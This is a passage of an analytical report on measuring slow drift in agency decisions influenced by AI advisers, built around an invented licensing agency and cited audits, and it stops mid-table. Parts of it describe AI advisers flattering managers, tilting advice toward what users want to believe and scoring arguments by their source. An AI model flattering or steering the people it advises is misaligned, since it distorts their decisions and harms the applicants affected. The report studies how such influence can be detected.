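# Detecting slow drift in institutional decisions caused by AI advisory systems

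## How AI advice enters institutional decisions

An AI adviser is a system that informs a decision that a person formally makes. It may score a case, recommend an action, summarise the evidence or draft the text that the person signs. Immigration offices, benefit agencies, ministries and members of parliament all use such systems. Official guidance in Germany, Switzerland and Britain warns staff mainly about false statements and discrimination, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a review by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Drift, a slower problem, gets less attention. It is a widening gap between the decisions an institution makes and those it would have made without the adviser, and it can arise when the adviser repeats a small push in one direction over thousands of cases and several years.

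### Scores, recommendations and text

A risk score places a case on a scale, which staff may see as a number or only as a coloured band. The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, had a tool that used nationality and other factors to rate visa applications red, amber or green, according to the immigration-law site EIN. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, the ministry withdrew the tool in 2020 under threat of litigation because it discriminated between nationalities. A rating leaves the decision open, but an officer who sees a red one probably expects problems before reading the application.

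AI advice can take the form of a recommended action. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool prioritises cases and proposes the next step, which a member of staff accepts or rejects. Accounts differ on what those steps include. In its *Decision notice* (2024), the UK's information regulator, the ICO, accepted the ministry's account that IPIC only ranks cases for attention and never recommends granting or refusing an application. Privacy International found references to settlement cases, bail conditions and deportations in training materials it obtained through freedom of information requests. The ministry also says that IPIC follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, which would make it a borderline case of AI, but staff receive advice in the same form either way.

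The newest kind of AI advice is text written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can summarise a file, answer questions about it or draft a letter. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two such tools. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. The other finds and summarises the ministry's policy notes on applicants' home countries.

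Text, such as a summary, is harder to audit than a score or a recommendation. An auditor can count how often officers followed a recommendation to refuse, but a summary can lead officers to a verdict through its selection of facts without stating one that can be counted.

### One file, from arrival to signature

This report compares methods using a common example, a licensing agency where 40 caseworkers decide 20,000 applications a year. The agency and its figures are invented. One applicant paid a fine six years ago, has a good reference from a former employer and left one question on the form blank. Before anyone reads the file, software may rate it, and the rating can determine which caseworker gets it and how closely that person looks.

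The caseworker then asks the adviser what the rules say about old fines. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* describes the usual sequence, as used in an early version of a chatbot that the British government built for its officials. The software retrieves the relevant chunks of documents and passes them to the language model, which writes an answer from them. The answer therefore depends heavily on the search. If the search finds the paragraph that makes a fine a ground for refusal but misses the instruction to disregard fines after five years, the answer and any decision based on it will reflect only the harsher half of the rules, even though the citations are accurate.

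The summary comes next. In the asylum pilot, specialists checked every summary before use and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. This kind of check catches factual errors but is less suited to catching uneven emphasis, such as when every statement is true but a fine gets three sentences and a reference gets half of one. Only 42% of the pilot users who answered a survey felt that the summary gave them the right amount of information, and the summaries did not show where in the transcript a reader could check them.

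The wording of a caseworker's question can also change the answer. A caseworker who types "is there a ground to refuse?" may well get a different answer from one who types "can we grant this?" AlgorithmWatch asked a language model for an evidence-based view on regulating AI, once for the office of a centre-left German politician and once for a centre-right one. In the first reply, the model described the evidence as favouring strong regulation, and in the second as favouring caution, with medium confidence both times. The two requests also stated opposite worries, so the politicians' names may not explain the reversal, and AlgorithmWatch saw no such effect in some of its other tests.

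The options shown on the screen can also affect the decision. The caseworker could grant the licence, refuse it, grant it with conditions, or write to the applicant about the blank answer. If the screen offers only "grant" and "refuse", some files that once led to a letter will now end in a refusal, even if the adviser recommended nothing.

The design of the screen can make an AI adviser's recommendation easier to accept than to reject. Privacy International found that officials must explain why they reject an IPIC recommendation, but not why they accept one. The Home Office replies that it sets no acceptance targets and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. That can be true even though rejecting one takes extra typing.

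Drafting is the last point at which AI advice enters a decision. "The applicant failed to disclose" and "the applicant did not mention" describe the same blank box, but a senior colleague skimming the letter will take them differently. Drafting also changes how much work each outcome takes. At the licensing agency, a refusal needs written reasons and a grant does not, so an adviser that produces a page of reasons in seconds makes refusing slightly easier. AI can also advise on text that a person wrote. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, describe a UK trade department tool that checks submissions to ministers and challenges their argument and evidence. They point out that when officials put an AI-generated summary into a submission, "their name is on it".

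A caseworker signs the decision, so it is formally a human one. None of the asylum staff that evaluators interviewed felt that the AI summaries had influenced their decisions. They may be right, but an officer who has never decided the same case without the summary cannot compare the outcomes.

### Where institutions use AI advice now

The asylum summariser has moved from pilot to daily work. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) said that it became operational on 27 April 2026 and that decision-makers must still read all the evidence in a case.

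The US federal inventory of AI uses for 2025 lists about 3,600, nearly 70% more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The growth rate is uncertain because NASA alone went from 18 entries to 425, a jump it attributes to changed reporting. The spread of chatbots is easier to interpret. More than three quarters of the largest agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the listed uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier, but also that 17 uses at the Social Security Administration, about half of its total, support service delivery and benefits processing.

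US rules treat an AI use as "high-impact", and attach safeguards to it, when the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. AI that informs a human decision can easily fall outside that definition. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in 2025, and 32 that had lost the equivalent label since 2024, more than half of them on the ground that they were not the principal basis for a decision. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the federal personnel agency took a similar position in August 2026, when it said that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that it would be much easier to judge whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would also be more useful for detecting drift.

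Parliaments are among the few institutions where outsiders can measure AI use, because their texts are public. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier on documents from before the chatbot era and machine-written versions of them, then ran it on newer documents. It flagged at least one paragraph as machine-written in 15.5% of UK written statements from the first four months of 2026 and 9.4% of Swedish motions from the 2025–26 session. For texts that predate public chatbots, the figures were 2.4% and 1% respectively, which roughly indicates the false-positive rate. The researchers found no text that disclosed the use of a language model. *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* (Delaryd, 2026) reports that the Swedish total is around 300 motions in one session, with no large differences between parties.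 Motions are only proposals, but they provide the wording that a parliament starts from.

Less public information is available about firms. *What AI's workplace adoption means for government agencies* (Breeden, 2026) discusses US Census data showing that workers use AI in their everyday jobs, but this use includes much more than advice on decisions.

The tools also change quickly. Redbox, the British government's chatbot, reached more than 6,000 users and 1.3 million messages, according to *Building better government*, by its makers at the Incubator for AI. They retired the code in December 2025, once Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini had become widely available to officials. By then the trade department had changed its own copy so much that it renamed it DBT Assist. Parlex, a research assistant for parliamentary records, was introduced in the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's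 office in November 2025. According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), the government had closed Parlex by May 2026, and the responsible minister said that commonly available platforms had superseded several of the closed pilots. An institution that monitors its decisions over four years will probably have used several AI tools in succession.

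### The licensing agency in numbers

Before the adviser arrived, the invented agency refused 20% of applications. The rate then rose by half a percentage point a year.

| Year | Refusal rate | Refusals | Above the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the adviser | 20.0% | 4,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 20.5% | 4,100 | 100 |
| 2 | 21.0% | 4,200 | 200 |
| 3 | 21.5% | 4,300 | 300 |
| 4 | 22.0% | 4,400 | 400 |

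That makes 1,000 additional refusals over four years. The table doesn't show whether the adviser caused them, since the applicants or the law may also have changed.

To find the cause, the agency could randomly decide, for each application, whether the caseworker sees the AI's advice. Hard files and strict caseworkers would then be spread about equally between the two groups, so a difference in refusals larger than chance would produce is evidence that the advice caused it. Comparing caseworkers who use the adviser with those who avoid it is less reliable, because the keen users may be newer or stricter, or have harder files. The Home Office selected the units for its asylum pilots by availability rather than at random, and warned in its evaluation of possible biases specific to a location or unit.

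Even if nothing about the agency changed, its refusal rate would vary by chance because some years bring more weak applications than others. The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p among n cases. For a 20% refusal rate among 20,000 applications, that is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20,000), or about 0.28 percentage points, which is 57 refusals. A stable agency's rate would fall within two standard errors of 20%, between 19.4% and 20.6%, in about 95 years out of 100. The 20.5% rate in year one is inside that range. The formula assumes that applications are independent of one another, so the real error is larger if they arrive in batches from one employer or one town.

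Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. When the agency compares two years, the error in both rates gives the difference a standard error of about 0.4 points. With the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, the agency would call a difference real only above roughly 0.8 points. It would detect a true rise of half a point about one time in four and a true rise of two points more than 99 times in 100, but it has to wait until year four for a two-point rise. Small pilots have much less power. The asylum summariser's trial logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. At a refusal rate of 20%, the true gap between groups of that size would have to be about 13 points to give an 80% chance of detection, and a two-point shift would almost certainly have gone undetected. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common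 nationality, and acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test fully for differences across all characteristics.

Most institutions check their decisions one at a time. In the asylum pilots, reviewers checked whether each decision in a sample held up. Similar shares held up with and without the tools, and no reviewer traced a failure to the summariser. Suppose the licensing agency does the same in year four and pulls 100 of its 4,400 refusals. About nine of them would not have occurred at the old refusal rate, but the reviewer can't tell which ones. The applicant with the old fine might be among them. The fine and the blank answer are both valid grounds for refusal, and the letter states them correctly, so the reviewer passes the file. Four years earlier, a caseworker might have written to the applicant about the blank and then granted the licence, which would have been just as defensible.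 The caseworkers wouldn't notice much either, because 400 extra refusals among 40 people is ten each, less than one a month. AlgorithmWatch calls collective skew of this kind "invisible to individual review". Detecting it requires comparing many files, with some account of how the agency would have decided them without the AI's advice.

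## What counts as drift

Suppose the licensing agency could decide every application twice, once with its AI adviser and once as an agency that had never bought one. The gap between the two sets of decisions in year t is

D(t) = R₁(t) − R₀(t)

Here R₁(t) is the refusal rate with the adviser, and R₀(t) is the rate the agency would have had without it, for the same applications in the same year. Drift means that D(t) moves further from zero over time, in either direction. The same subtraction works for other decisions, such as the share of licences that carry conditions. The agency can observe only R₁(t). It has to estimate R₀(t), because nobody made those decisions without the adviser.

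### Why last year is the wrong comparison

The obvious check is to compare this year's refusal rate with last year's, but that change has two parts:

R₁(t) − R₁(t−1) = [R₀(t) − R₀(t−1)] + [D(t) − D(t−1)]

The R₀ bracket is the change that would have happened without the adviser, and the D bracket is the change in the adviser's effect. An annual report shows only their sum. The agency's reported refusal rate rose from 20% to 22% over four years. If weaker applications alone would have raised it to 21.5%, D(4) is half a percentage point, or 100 refusals a year. If applications improved and the agency would have refused only 19% without the adviser, D(4) is three points, or 600 refusals a year.

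Changes in different groups can also cancel out in the overall rate. If the adviser leads to 200 more refusals of people with old fines and 200 fewer of people with missing references, D(t) is zero for applicants as a whole but not for either group.

### What "without the adviser" means

"Without the adviser" could mean that a caseworker doesn't see the advice today, or that the agency never adopted the adviser at all. Decisions can differ between these two cases, because years of advice may change how people decide when they don't have it.

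*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines the quantities needed to tell them apart. The global effect compares people who have always had an algorithm's help with people who have never had it. It is the sum of an immediate effect, which is what advice does the first time someone receives it, and a habituation effect, which compares people receiving advice after long use with people receiving the same advice for the first time. A separate skilling effect compares people who have just lost the algorithm with people who never had it.

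Suppose that in year four the agency's caseworkers would refuse 20% if they had never had the adviser, 20.5% on seeing its advice for the first time, and 22% after four years of use. The global effect is two percentage points, of which 0.5 is immediate and 1.5 is habituation. Suppose also that the experienced caseworkers refuse 21% without the advice. Comparing their decisions with and without it shows a gap of only one point, because the skilling effect has already raised their unaided refusal rate from 20% to 21%. D(t) includes the full two points because its baseline is an agency that never adopted the adviser.

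Wang and Baiocchi define their effects in terms of outcomes, such as patients' health, and assume that nobody updates the algorithm during a trial. D(t) concerns decisions and has to cover updates to the algorithm and its replacement.

D(t) may shrink over time. In the experiment reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts who received advice continuously became less willing to accept it, while experts whose AI sometimes abstained did not. An adviser whose users become less willing to accept its advice could have a large effect in its first year and a small one in its fourth.

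### Changes that are not drift

In a recession, the agency may receive weaker applications and refuse more of them. It would have done so without the adviser too, so R₁ and R₀ rise together and D(t) doesn't change. But a change in the mix of applicants can turn a constant lean into drift. A lean is a consistent difference between the adviser's recommendations and a reference standard such as the written rules. Suppose the adviser adds ten percentage points to the refusal rate of people with old fines and nothing to anyone else's. If those people make up 5% of applicants, D(t) is half a point. If their share grows to 20%, D(t) rises to two points, even though neither the software nor the caseworkers have changed.

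A lawful policy change normally does not affect D(t). If parliament makes unpaid tax a ground for refusal, for example, refusals rise with or without the adviser.

A one-time step at adoption isn't drift, though it does create a gap. If refusals jump by two points in the adviser's first month and the gap then stays at two points, the adviser causes 400 extra refusals a year. That could be a serious problem, but it is easier to find than drift because the agency knows which date to check.

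In principle, random variation cancels out of D(t), because both rates cover the same files and an unlucky batch raises both. The variation returns when the agency estimates R₀(t) from a sample or from other years.

Engineers use "model drift" to mean a loss of accuracy that occurs when the world changes and no longer matches the data a model was built on. A licensing model may, for example, rate a new kind of business inaccurately. If caseworkers notice and ignore those ratings, the agency's decisions won't drift. But if caseworkers gradually stop checking a model's recommendations, decisions can drift even though the model and its accuracy haven't changed, so a vendor's accuracy figures can't rule out drift.

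### Four test cases

The table applies the definition to the agency's slow push toward refusal and to four harder cases. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Refusals with the adviser, years 1 to 4 | Refusals without it | D(t), in points | Drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow push toward refusal | 20.5% rising to 22% | 20% throughout | 0.5 to 2 | Yes |
| Advice corrects an old injustice | 19.5% falling to 17% | 20% throughout | −0.5 to −3 | Yes |
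| New government wants more refusals | 20% rising to 25% | 20% rising to 25% | 0 throughout | No |
| Vendor update in year 3 | 20%, then 22% | 20% throughout | 0, then 2 | No, a single step |
| Adviser flatters managers | 20% throughout | 19.5% falling to 17% | 0.5 to 3 | Yes |

In the injustice case, caseworkers have for years refused people over fines more than five years old, which the rules require them to disregard. The adviser cites this rule every time, and each year more caseworkers follow it. This change is drift because the definition doesn't depend on whether decisions get better or worse.

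Whether the new government's extra refusals count as drift depends on how it gets them. Governments are entitled to change policy, and if this one publishes stricter rules, caseworkers would apply them with or without the adviser, so D(t) is zero. But a ministry could instead publish nothing and ask the vendor to make the adviser stricter. If it could not have made the same change openly, the extra refusals belong in D(t), because applicants and courts can't read a policy that exists only in a vendor's settings.

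A single vendor update that shifts decisions overnight widens the gap once. It calls for the same response as a step at adoption, which is to find the date and compare the decisions before and after it. But four annual updates that each add half a percentage point would produce the agency's rise from 20% to 22%, and each would be small enough to pass for chance. The definition has to count such a series as drift, because otherwise a vendor could avoid the label by splitting a large change into several small updates.

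The flattering adviser is the hardest case. Suppose evidence builds up that old fines don't predict misconduct. Without the adviser, the agency's managers would have relaxed their practice year by year. Instead, they ask the adviser whether the present practice is sound, and it says yes. Refusals stay at 20%, so the chart of refusals is flat, even though by year four the agency is refusing 600 people a year whom it would have licensed without the adviser.

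*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) formally models how this could happen. The AI in the model knows more than its user and has two goals, accuracy and the user's perceived welfare, so it tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe. Users who expect the tilt can discount its predictable part, but they still learn less because the advice varies less with the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt treat the AI's agreement as stronger evidence than it is. The model concerns individuals who seek political advice, so applying it to a licensing agency is an extrapolation. *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026) warns of the same problem at the top of institutions, where AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions to them with the authority of objective analysis.

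Hiding the advice from caseworkers wouldn't reveal this kind of drift, because every file would still fall under the practice the managers kept. The counterfactual has to include the rules the agency would have written without the advice, which are much harder to estimate than a decision on a single file.

The political scientists Galvin and Hacker, in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use "policy drift" for a similar problem, in which a policy's outcomes change because nobody updates its rules as circumstances change. For example, inflation can slowly make a fee waiver worthless. That can happen without AI, whereas in the flattery case the adviser is the reason nobody updates the rules. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, point out that inaction is difficult to see, so the concept demands a lot of evidence. The agency would need some sign that it had been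 about to change, such as a draft reform that managers dropped after consulting the adviser.

### Who chooses the baseline

Because nobody can observe R₀(t), an agency has to compare its decisions with a stand-in. This baseline might be the last year before the agency introduced the adviser, a set of files that staff decide without advice, or the written rules as a panel of senior staff would apply them. In the injustice case, the fall to 17% looks like a departure from normal practice when compared with the last year before the adviser, but like a return to the law when compared with the written rules. Choosing between these baselines means deciding which pattern of decisions has official standing, which can't be settled with statistics. The choice should therefore lie with whoever is responsible for the agency's policy, rather than with the vendor, which has an interest in a baseline that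 makes its product look harmless.

The right to reset the baseline matters as much as the initial choice of baseline. If the agency resets it to last year's figure every January, a drift of half a point a year will usually look like chance variation, however long it lasts.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that human judgment was never a fixed point of reference and that a baseline free of AI may no longer exist. The paper is about people who hand their own deliberation to AI systems, and it makes the point about baselines when discussing training data. Developers can filter out machine-written text, but they can't remove the influence that earlier models have already had on the people who write the rest. The agency would have the same problem if it used a new recruit's unaided decisions as a baseline, since the recruit may have used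 chatbots all through university. It would do well to store a large sample of files, decisions and reasons before it adopts an AI adviser, because it can't collect one afterwards. The sample will become less representative as the law and the applicants change.

### Two published accounts of drift

Researchers have described slow AI influence in ways that partly overlap with D(t). *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) focuses on control and uses the term "procedural drift" for small, cumulative changes in what information reaches a decision-maker, how staff or software prepare the options, and which signals count as good performance. Practical power moves to whoever manages the information, while formal authority stays where it was.

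The name comes from imperial China. After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors relied on eunuchs to carry urgent military messages, and the eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Under the Ming dynasty, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could reject the draft, but he would then have to work out a new answer, so he generally approved it. Niu sees modern counterparts in the software that retrieves documents for a language model and in the drafts the model writes.

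Procedural drift can occur while D(t) stays at zero. The licensing agency could hand control of its process to its adviser, letting it select every document and draft every letter, and still reach the decisions it would have reached alone. Niu's account is therefore more useful for identifying where drift could start than for measuring whether it has started.

Niu's modern cases are the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk model treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically raised debts against welfare recipients. Both show that harm can build up for a long time before the public hears of it. But in Niu's account, both systems were harsh from the start, so the cases are closer to a sudden change at adoption than to a gradual one.

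Niu also offers some cross-national evidence. If digital administrations absorb their failures internally, fewer AI failures should become public as a country puts more services online. Niu follows ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a UN index of online public services and the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported AI failures. As predicted, a rise of 0.1 on the index's usual scale from 0 to 1 goes with a chance roughly ten percentage points lower that the database records any incident in that country the next year. When the database does record incidents, digitisation doesn't predict how many.

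This is weak support. The main estimate uses 80 observations and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A second model is significant at the 5% level but covers only six countries, because the other four had recorded incidents in every year or in none. The UN publishes its index every two years, so an annual panel contains fewer real measurements than it appears to. More importantly, the data cover online services and public reports of failure, not AI advice or the decisions that follow it. Few recorded incidents could also mean that a country has fewer failures. Niu accepts that the data can't rule this out and calls the exercise a "plausibility probe".

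*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) starts from the individual user. It defines drift as a gradual, often unnoticed shift from a baseline toward a state "that the system would not typically reach on its own". This definition is closer to D(t) than Niu's because it contains a counterfactual. Cognitive drift is a change in beliefs, in confidence or in what someone accepts as adequate evidence. Behavioural drift is a change in what the person does, such as checking fewer answers or delegating more. A caseworker might first feel that a summary is enough, and later stop opening the transcript.

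Lopez-Lopez and colleagues' account also covers people who never use the AI. One person's lower standard of proof can become normal in a family or an office, so a caseworker who avoids the AI may still pick up the lower standard from colleagues. A comparison of users with non-users would then understate the drift, because both groups have drifted. Wang and Baiocchi's effects, by contrast, depend on the assumption that each person's decisions reflect only that person's own exposure, which is doubtful in an office where 40 people share lunch and difficult files. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues' framework has no data of its own, so it doesn't show how large such spillovers are.

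### Does drift toward better decisions need detecting?

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues stress that drift "is not inherently harmful", since repeated use of AI can also help people learn. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno likewise accept that AI advice can improve poor decisions. That suggests an argument for leaving some drift alone:

1. An institution should care how good its decisions are, not how it came to make them.
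2. The adviser is moving decisions toward better ones.
3. Looking for drift costs money, and it may mean withholding good advice from some applicants.
4. So the institution should not look for it.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that decisions are getting better. The agency can't know this without establishing which decisions changed and in which direction, and the argument treats that work as unnecessary. At most, it follows that an agency need not undo a drift it has found to be good. It would still have to keep watching, because the next vendor update could push decisions the other way.

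Withholding useful advice from some files does harm, but probably not much. Suppose advice prevents three wrongful refusals in every 100 applications, and the agency withholds it from 5% of its files, or 1,000 applications a year. This would lead to about 30 additional wrongful refusals a year. If the advice is instead causing wrongful refusals at the same rate, it is harming about 600 people a year. Once an agency had good evidence that the advice helps, it could reasonably withhold it from fewer files.

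Anyone who calls decisions "better" also needs to specify for whom. A fall in refusals helps applicants with old fines, but some of the risk may fall on their future customers. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how AI systems settle such questions before anyone decides a case, by turning need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and risk into a probability. If the agency judges its decisions by the adviser's own risk score, they will seem to improve as staff follow the adviser more closely. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also point to research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on one algorithm that makes each of them more accurate but leaves society worse off. An applicant whom one agency wrongly refuses could ordinarily try another, but that doesn't help if every agency makes the same mistake.

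The premise that only quality matters is also open to challenge. A licensing agency applies rules that other people made, and a legislature that chose strict rules is entitled to get them even if lenient ones would work better. The people who signed the individual letters didn't authorise the overall shift, because none of them saw it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with research teams, sets a demanding test for human approval: the person must be able to inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and genuinely override the recommendation. A caseworker might meet that test for one file, but nobody at the agency meets it for an unmeasured two-point change.

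The same work suggests stronger authorisation for actions that are difficult to reverse, and slow drift can become difficult to reverse without looking like a major step. Even if the agency switches the adviser off in a day, it can't recover the businesses that refused applicants would have opened, or quickly retrain caseworkers who have forgotten how to weigh a file alone. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes another obstacle to reversal, in which models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them and then learn from the reinforced versions, until contrary evidence has little effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that whole societies could lose influence over their institutions through small steps, even if no AI seeks power. These are hypotheses about the long run, but they give an institution a reason to measure drift early, while it still has staff who remember how they worked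 before.

D(t) measures only the difference between aided and unaided decisions, because neither kind is right by default. Defenders of the adviser rightly point out that the old 20% refusal rate reflected the habits, workload and misreading of the rule on fines of 40 people, and that treating every departure from it as damage would protect old mistakes. If the agency finds that its adviser has brought refusals down to 17% and approves of the reasons, it can publish a clear instruction on old fines and make the new pattern its baseline. Applicants could then read the policy, and a court could review it.

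## Testing the advice for a consistent lean

An agency can test its adviser's recommendations before any caseworker acts on them. It can submit the same file as often as it likes without affecting an applicant. What it looks for is a lean, measured against a stated reference standard. Over n files,

L = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − sᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the probability that the adviser recommends refusing file i, and sᵢ is 1 if the reference standard would refuse it and 0 otherwise. The size and sign of L depend on the reference standard. Suppose the licensing agency submits 100 files from applicants with old fines, and the adviser recommends refusing 30 of them.

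| Reference standard | Refusals among the same 100 files | Lean, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The written rules, strictly applied | 20 | +10 |
| A panel of senior staff | 26 | +4 |
| Caseworkers' decisions before the adviser | 34 | −4 |
| Another vendor's model | 30 | 0 |

The adviser is harsher than the law but milder than past practice, because caseworkers used to count fines that the rules told them to disregard. None of these references is perfect. Rules leave room for discretion, panels are expensive and their members disagree, and past practice includes mistakes. Another model is the cheapest reference, but it may have the same lean as the adviser.

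A budgeting experiment found a large lean shared by four models. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among twelve areas. Each model did this six times for Spain and six times for Germany. The researchers compared the results with past practice, using approximate European spending shares from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Pensions take 40–45% of actual social spending, but the models gave them an average of 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany. They gave housing more than four times its actual share of about 2%. Comparing the models with one another would have revealed that Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6% and GPT-4o only 7.9%, but not that all four were far below actual spending.

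The true gap is probably smaller. The reference shares leave out education and justice, which the models also had to fund, yet they already add up to about 94%. The prompts also described housing shortages in both countries and high youth unemployment in Spain, so a model that moved money toward housing and jobs may have been responding to the problems it was given. The experiment shows a lean relative to current spending, which may differ from what either country ought to spend.

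### Lean, error and random variation

An adviser that wrongly recommends five refusals and five grants has made ten errors, but its refusal rate has no lean because the errors cancel out. An adviser can also lean without stating anything false, for example by always mentioning the fine first.

Accuracy tests can miss important differences between models. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. Each model correctly identified whether a comment supported the rule in about 93% to 96% of a checked sample. But when the models named each comment's main argument in their own words, GPT-5.4 produced 237 themes on average and Mistral Medium only 137. The overlap between two models' lists of themes averaged 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13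 between differently worded prompts to the same model. Some of this gap reflects vocabulary, because two models can name the same theme differently. Giving the models a fixed list of 17 categories removed the deepest disagreements, but Najera and colleagues argue that the list only hid them. Officials who relied on one model's themes could form a different view of public opinion from officials who relied on another's.

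Random variation is the difference between answers to the same question. In the budget experiment, DeepSeek gave Spanish health care between 7% and 24% of the budget, depending on the run, so a single query could have made it look biased either against health care or in favor of it. Claude's share for Spanish pensions stayed between 24% and 26%, so an unlucky run can't explain its distance from the reference.

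Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán report that most differences between the models are statistically significant, but their tests overstate the evidence. They use the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups. Its statistic cannot exceed 36 for two groups of six runs, yet they report 555 for one such comparison. They apparently counted each of the five pension sub-categories as a separate observation, although items from the same run aren't independent because they share a fixed budget. The evidence for the pension gap between Claude and GPT-4o in Spain doesn't depend on these tests, since the two models' results don't overlap.

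### The paired-question audit

A paired-question audit compares the adviser's answers to two versions of the same file. It doesn't need a correct decision for each file, only a judgment that the feature that differs between the versions shouldn't matter. The licensing agency could run one as follows:

1. Draw 200 real files at random from the archive and remove identifying details.
2. Make a second version of each file that changes only one feature, such as the applicant's nationality.
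3. Submit each version ten times, in a new session each time, with the same settings. This gives 4,000 answers.
4. For each file, subtract the share of refusals in one version from the share in the other, then average the 200 differences.
5. Adjust the threshold for significance to the number of features tested.

Suppose the average difference is four percentage points and the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is 25/√200, or about 1.8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2.4% of the time. If nationality is the only feature tested, this result is significant at the usual 5% threshold. But if the agency tests 20 features that make no difference, and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at that threshold (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests,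 which gives 0.25% here, so the result for nationality is no longer significant. The agency should then repeat that test on new files. With 400 new files, the same four-point gap would be significant even at the stricter threshold.

It usually helps more to add files than to repeat the questions. If the true effect varies between files with variance τ², single answers vary with variance σ², and the adviser answers each version k times, then

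SE² = (τ² + 2σ²/k) / n

Repetition shrinks only the second term, while more files shrink both.

The agency should also write down how it will analyze the answers before it sees any, and check the scoring on files where it knows the right score. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a preregistered test of whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them, discloses that its registered code reversed the scoring scale for two question templates.

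For summaries, an auditor can compare how often the two versions mention health problems, or how directly they describe them. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* applied this approach to case notes. Summaries by Google's Gemma emphasized men's physical and mental health more than women's, and used phrases such as "he is disabled" for men but "she requires assistance" for women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference on the same measures.

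### Who is asking, and who is making the argument

AlgorithmWatch's tests show why an audit should change one feature at a time. The model's verdict on AI regulation flipped between a centre-left and a centre-right politician, but the worry stated in the request changed too. Both requests were also emails in a single prompt that included the instruction to be "maximally helpful to this recipient". Four emails sent separately, pairing each name with each worry, would distinguish the effect of the name from that of the worry.

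In another test, AlgorithmWatch changed only the stated source of an argument. A model scored a case for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to KOF, an economic research institute at ETH Zurich, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation. The explanation for the lower score was that the foundation had long opposed nuclear power, which made the attribution "highly implausible". People may instead conclude that an argument must be strong if it has convinced an opponent. AlgorithmWatch describes its tests as small-scale and did not try to measure how often such shifts happen.

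*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), a technical paper whose author also co-wrote the review, describes the method. Loi ran 26 evaluations with Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which one model questions another and a judge model scores the transcript. Most runs presented the same argument seven times in one conversation, first with no source and then with different ones, so the model being tested could see its earlier scores. In eight runs, the scores didn't change.

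Loi's log includes three runs in which Claude Sonnet 4 scored the same argument about AI regulation under seven conditions. In two runs, the earlier answers stayed in the conversation, and the scores varied by 0.25 and 0.30. In the third, the auditor deleted the earlier answers before each new request, and the scores varied by only 0.03. The conversation history may therefore explain much of the variation in the other two runs. One run with a different prompt layout isn't enough to confirm this, but it is a good reason to start a new session for every question.

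A preregistered follow-up, which Loi summarises, did start afresh each time. It collected 2,976 ratings of six fixed texts from five chat systems and a separate evaluation system called Jev, and paired each text with different sources. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave these average scores:

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
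| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.281 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

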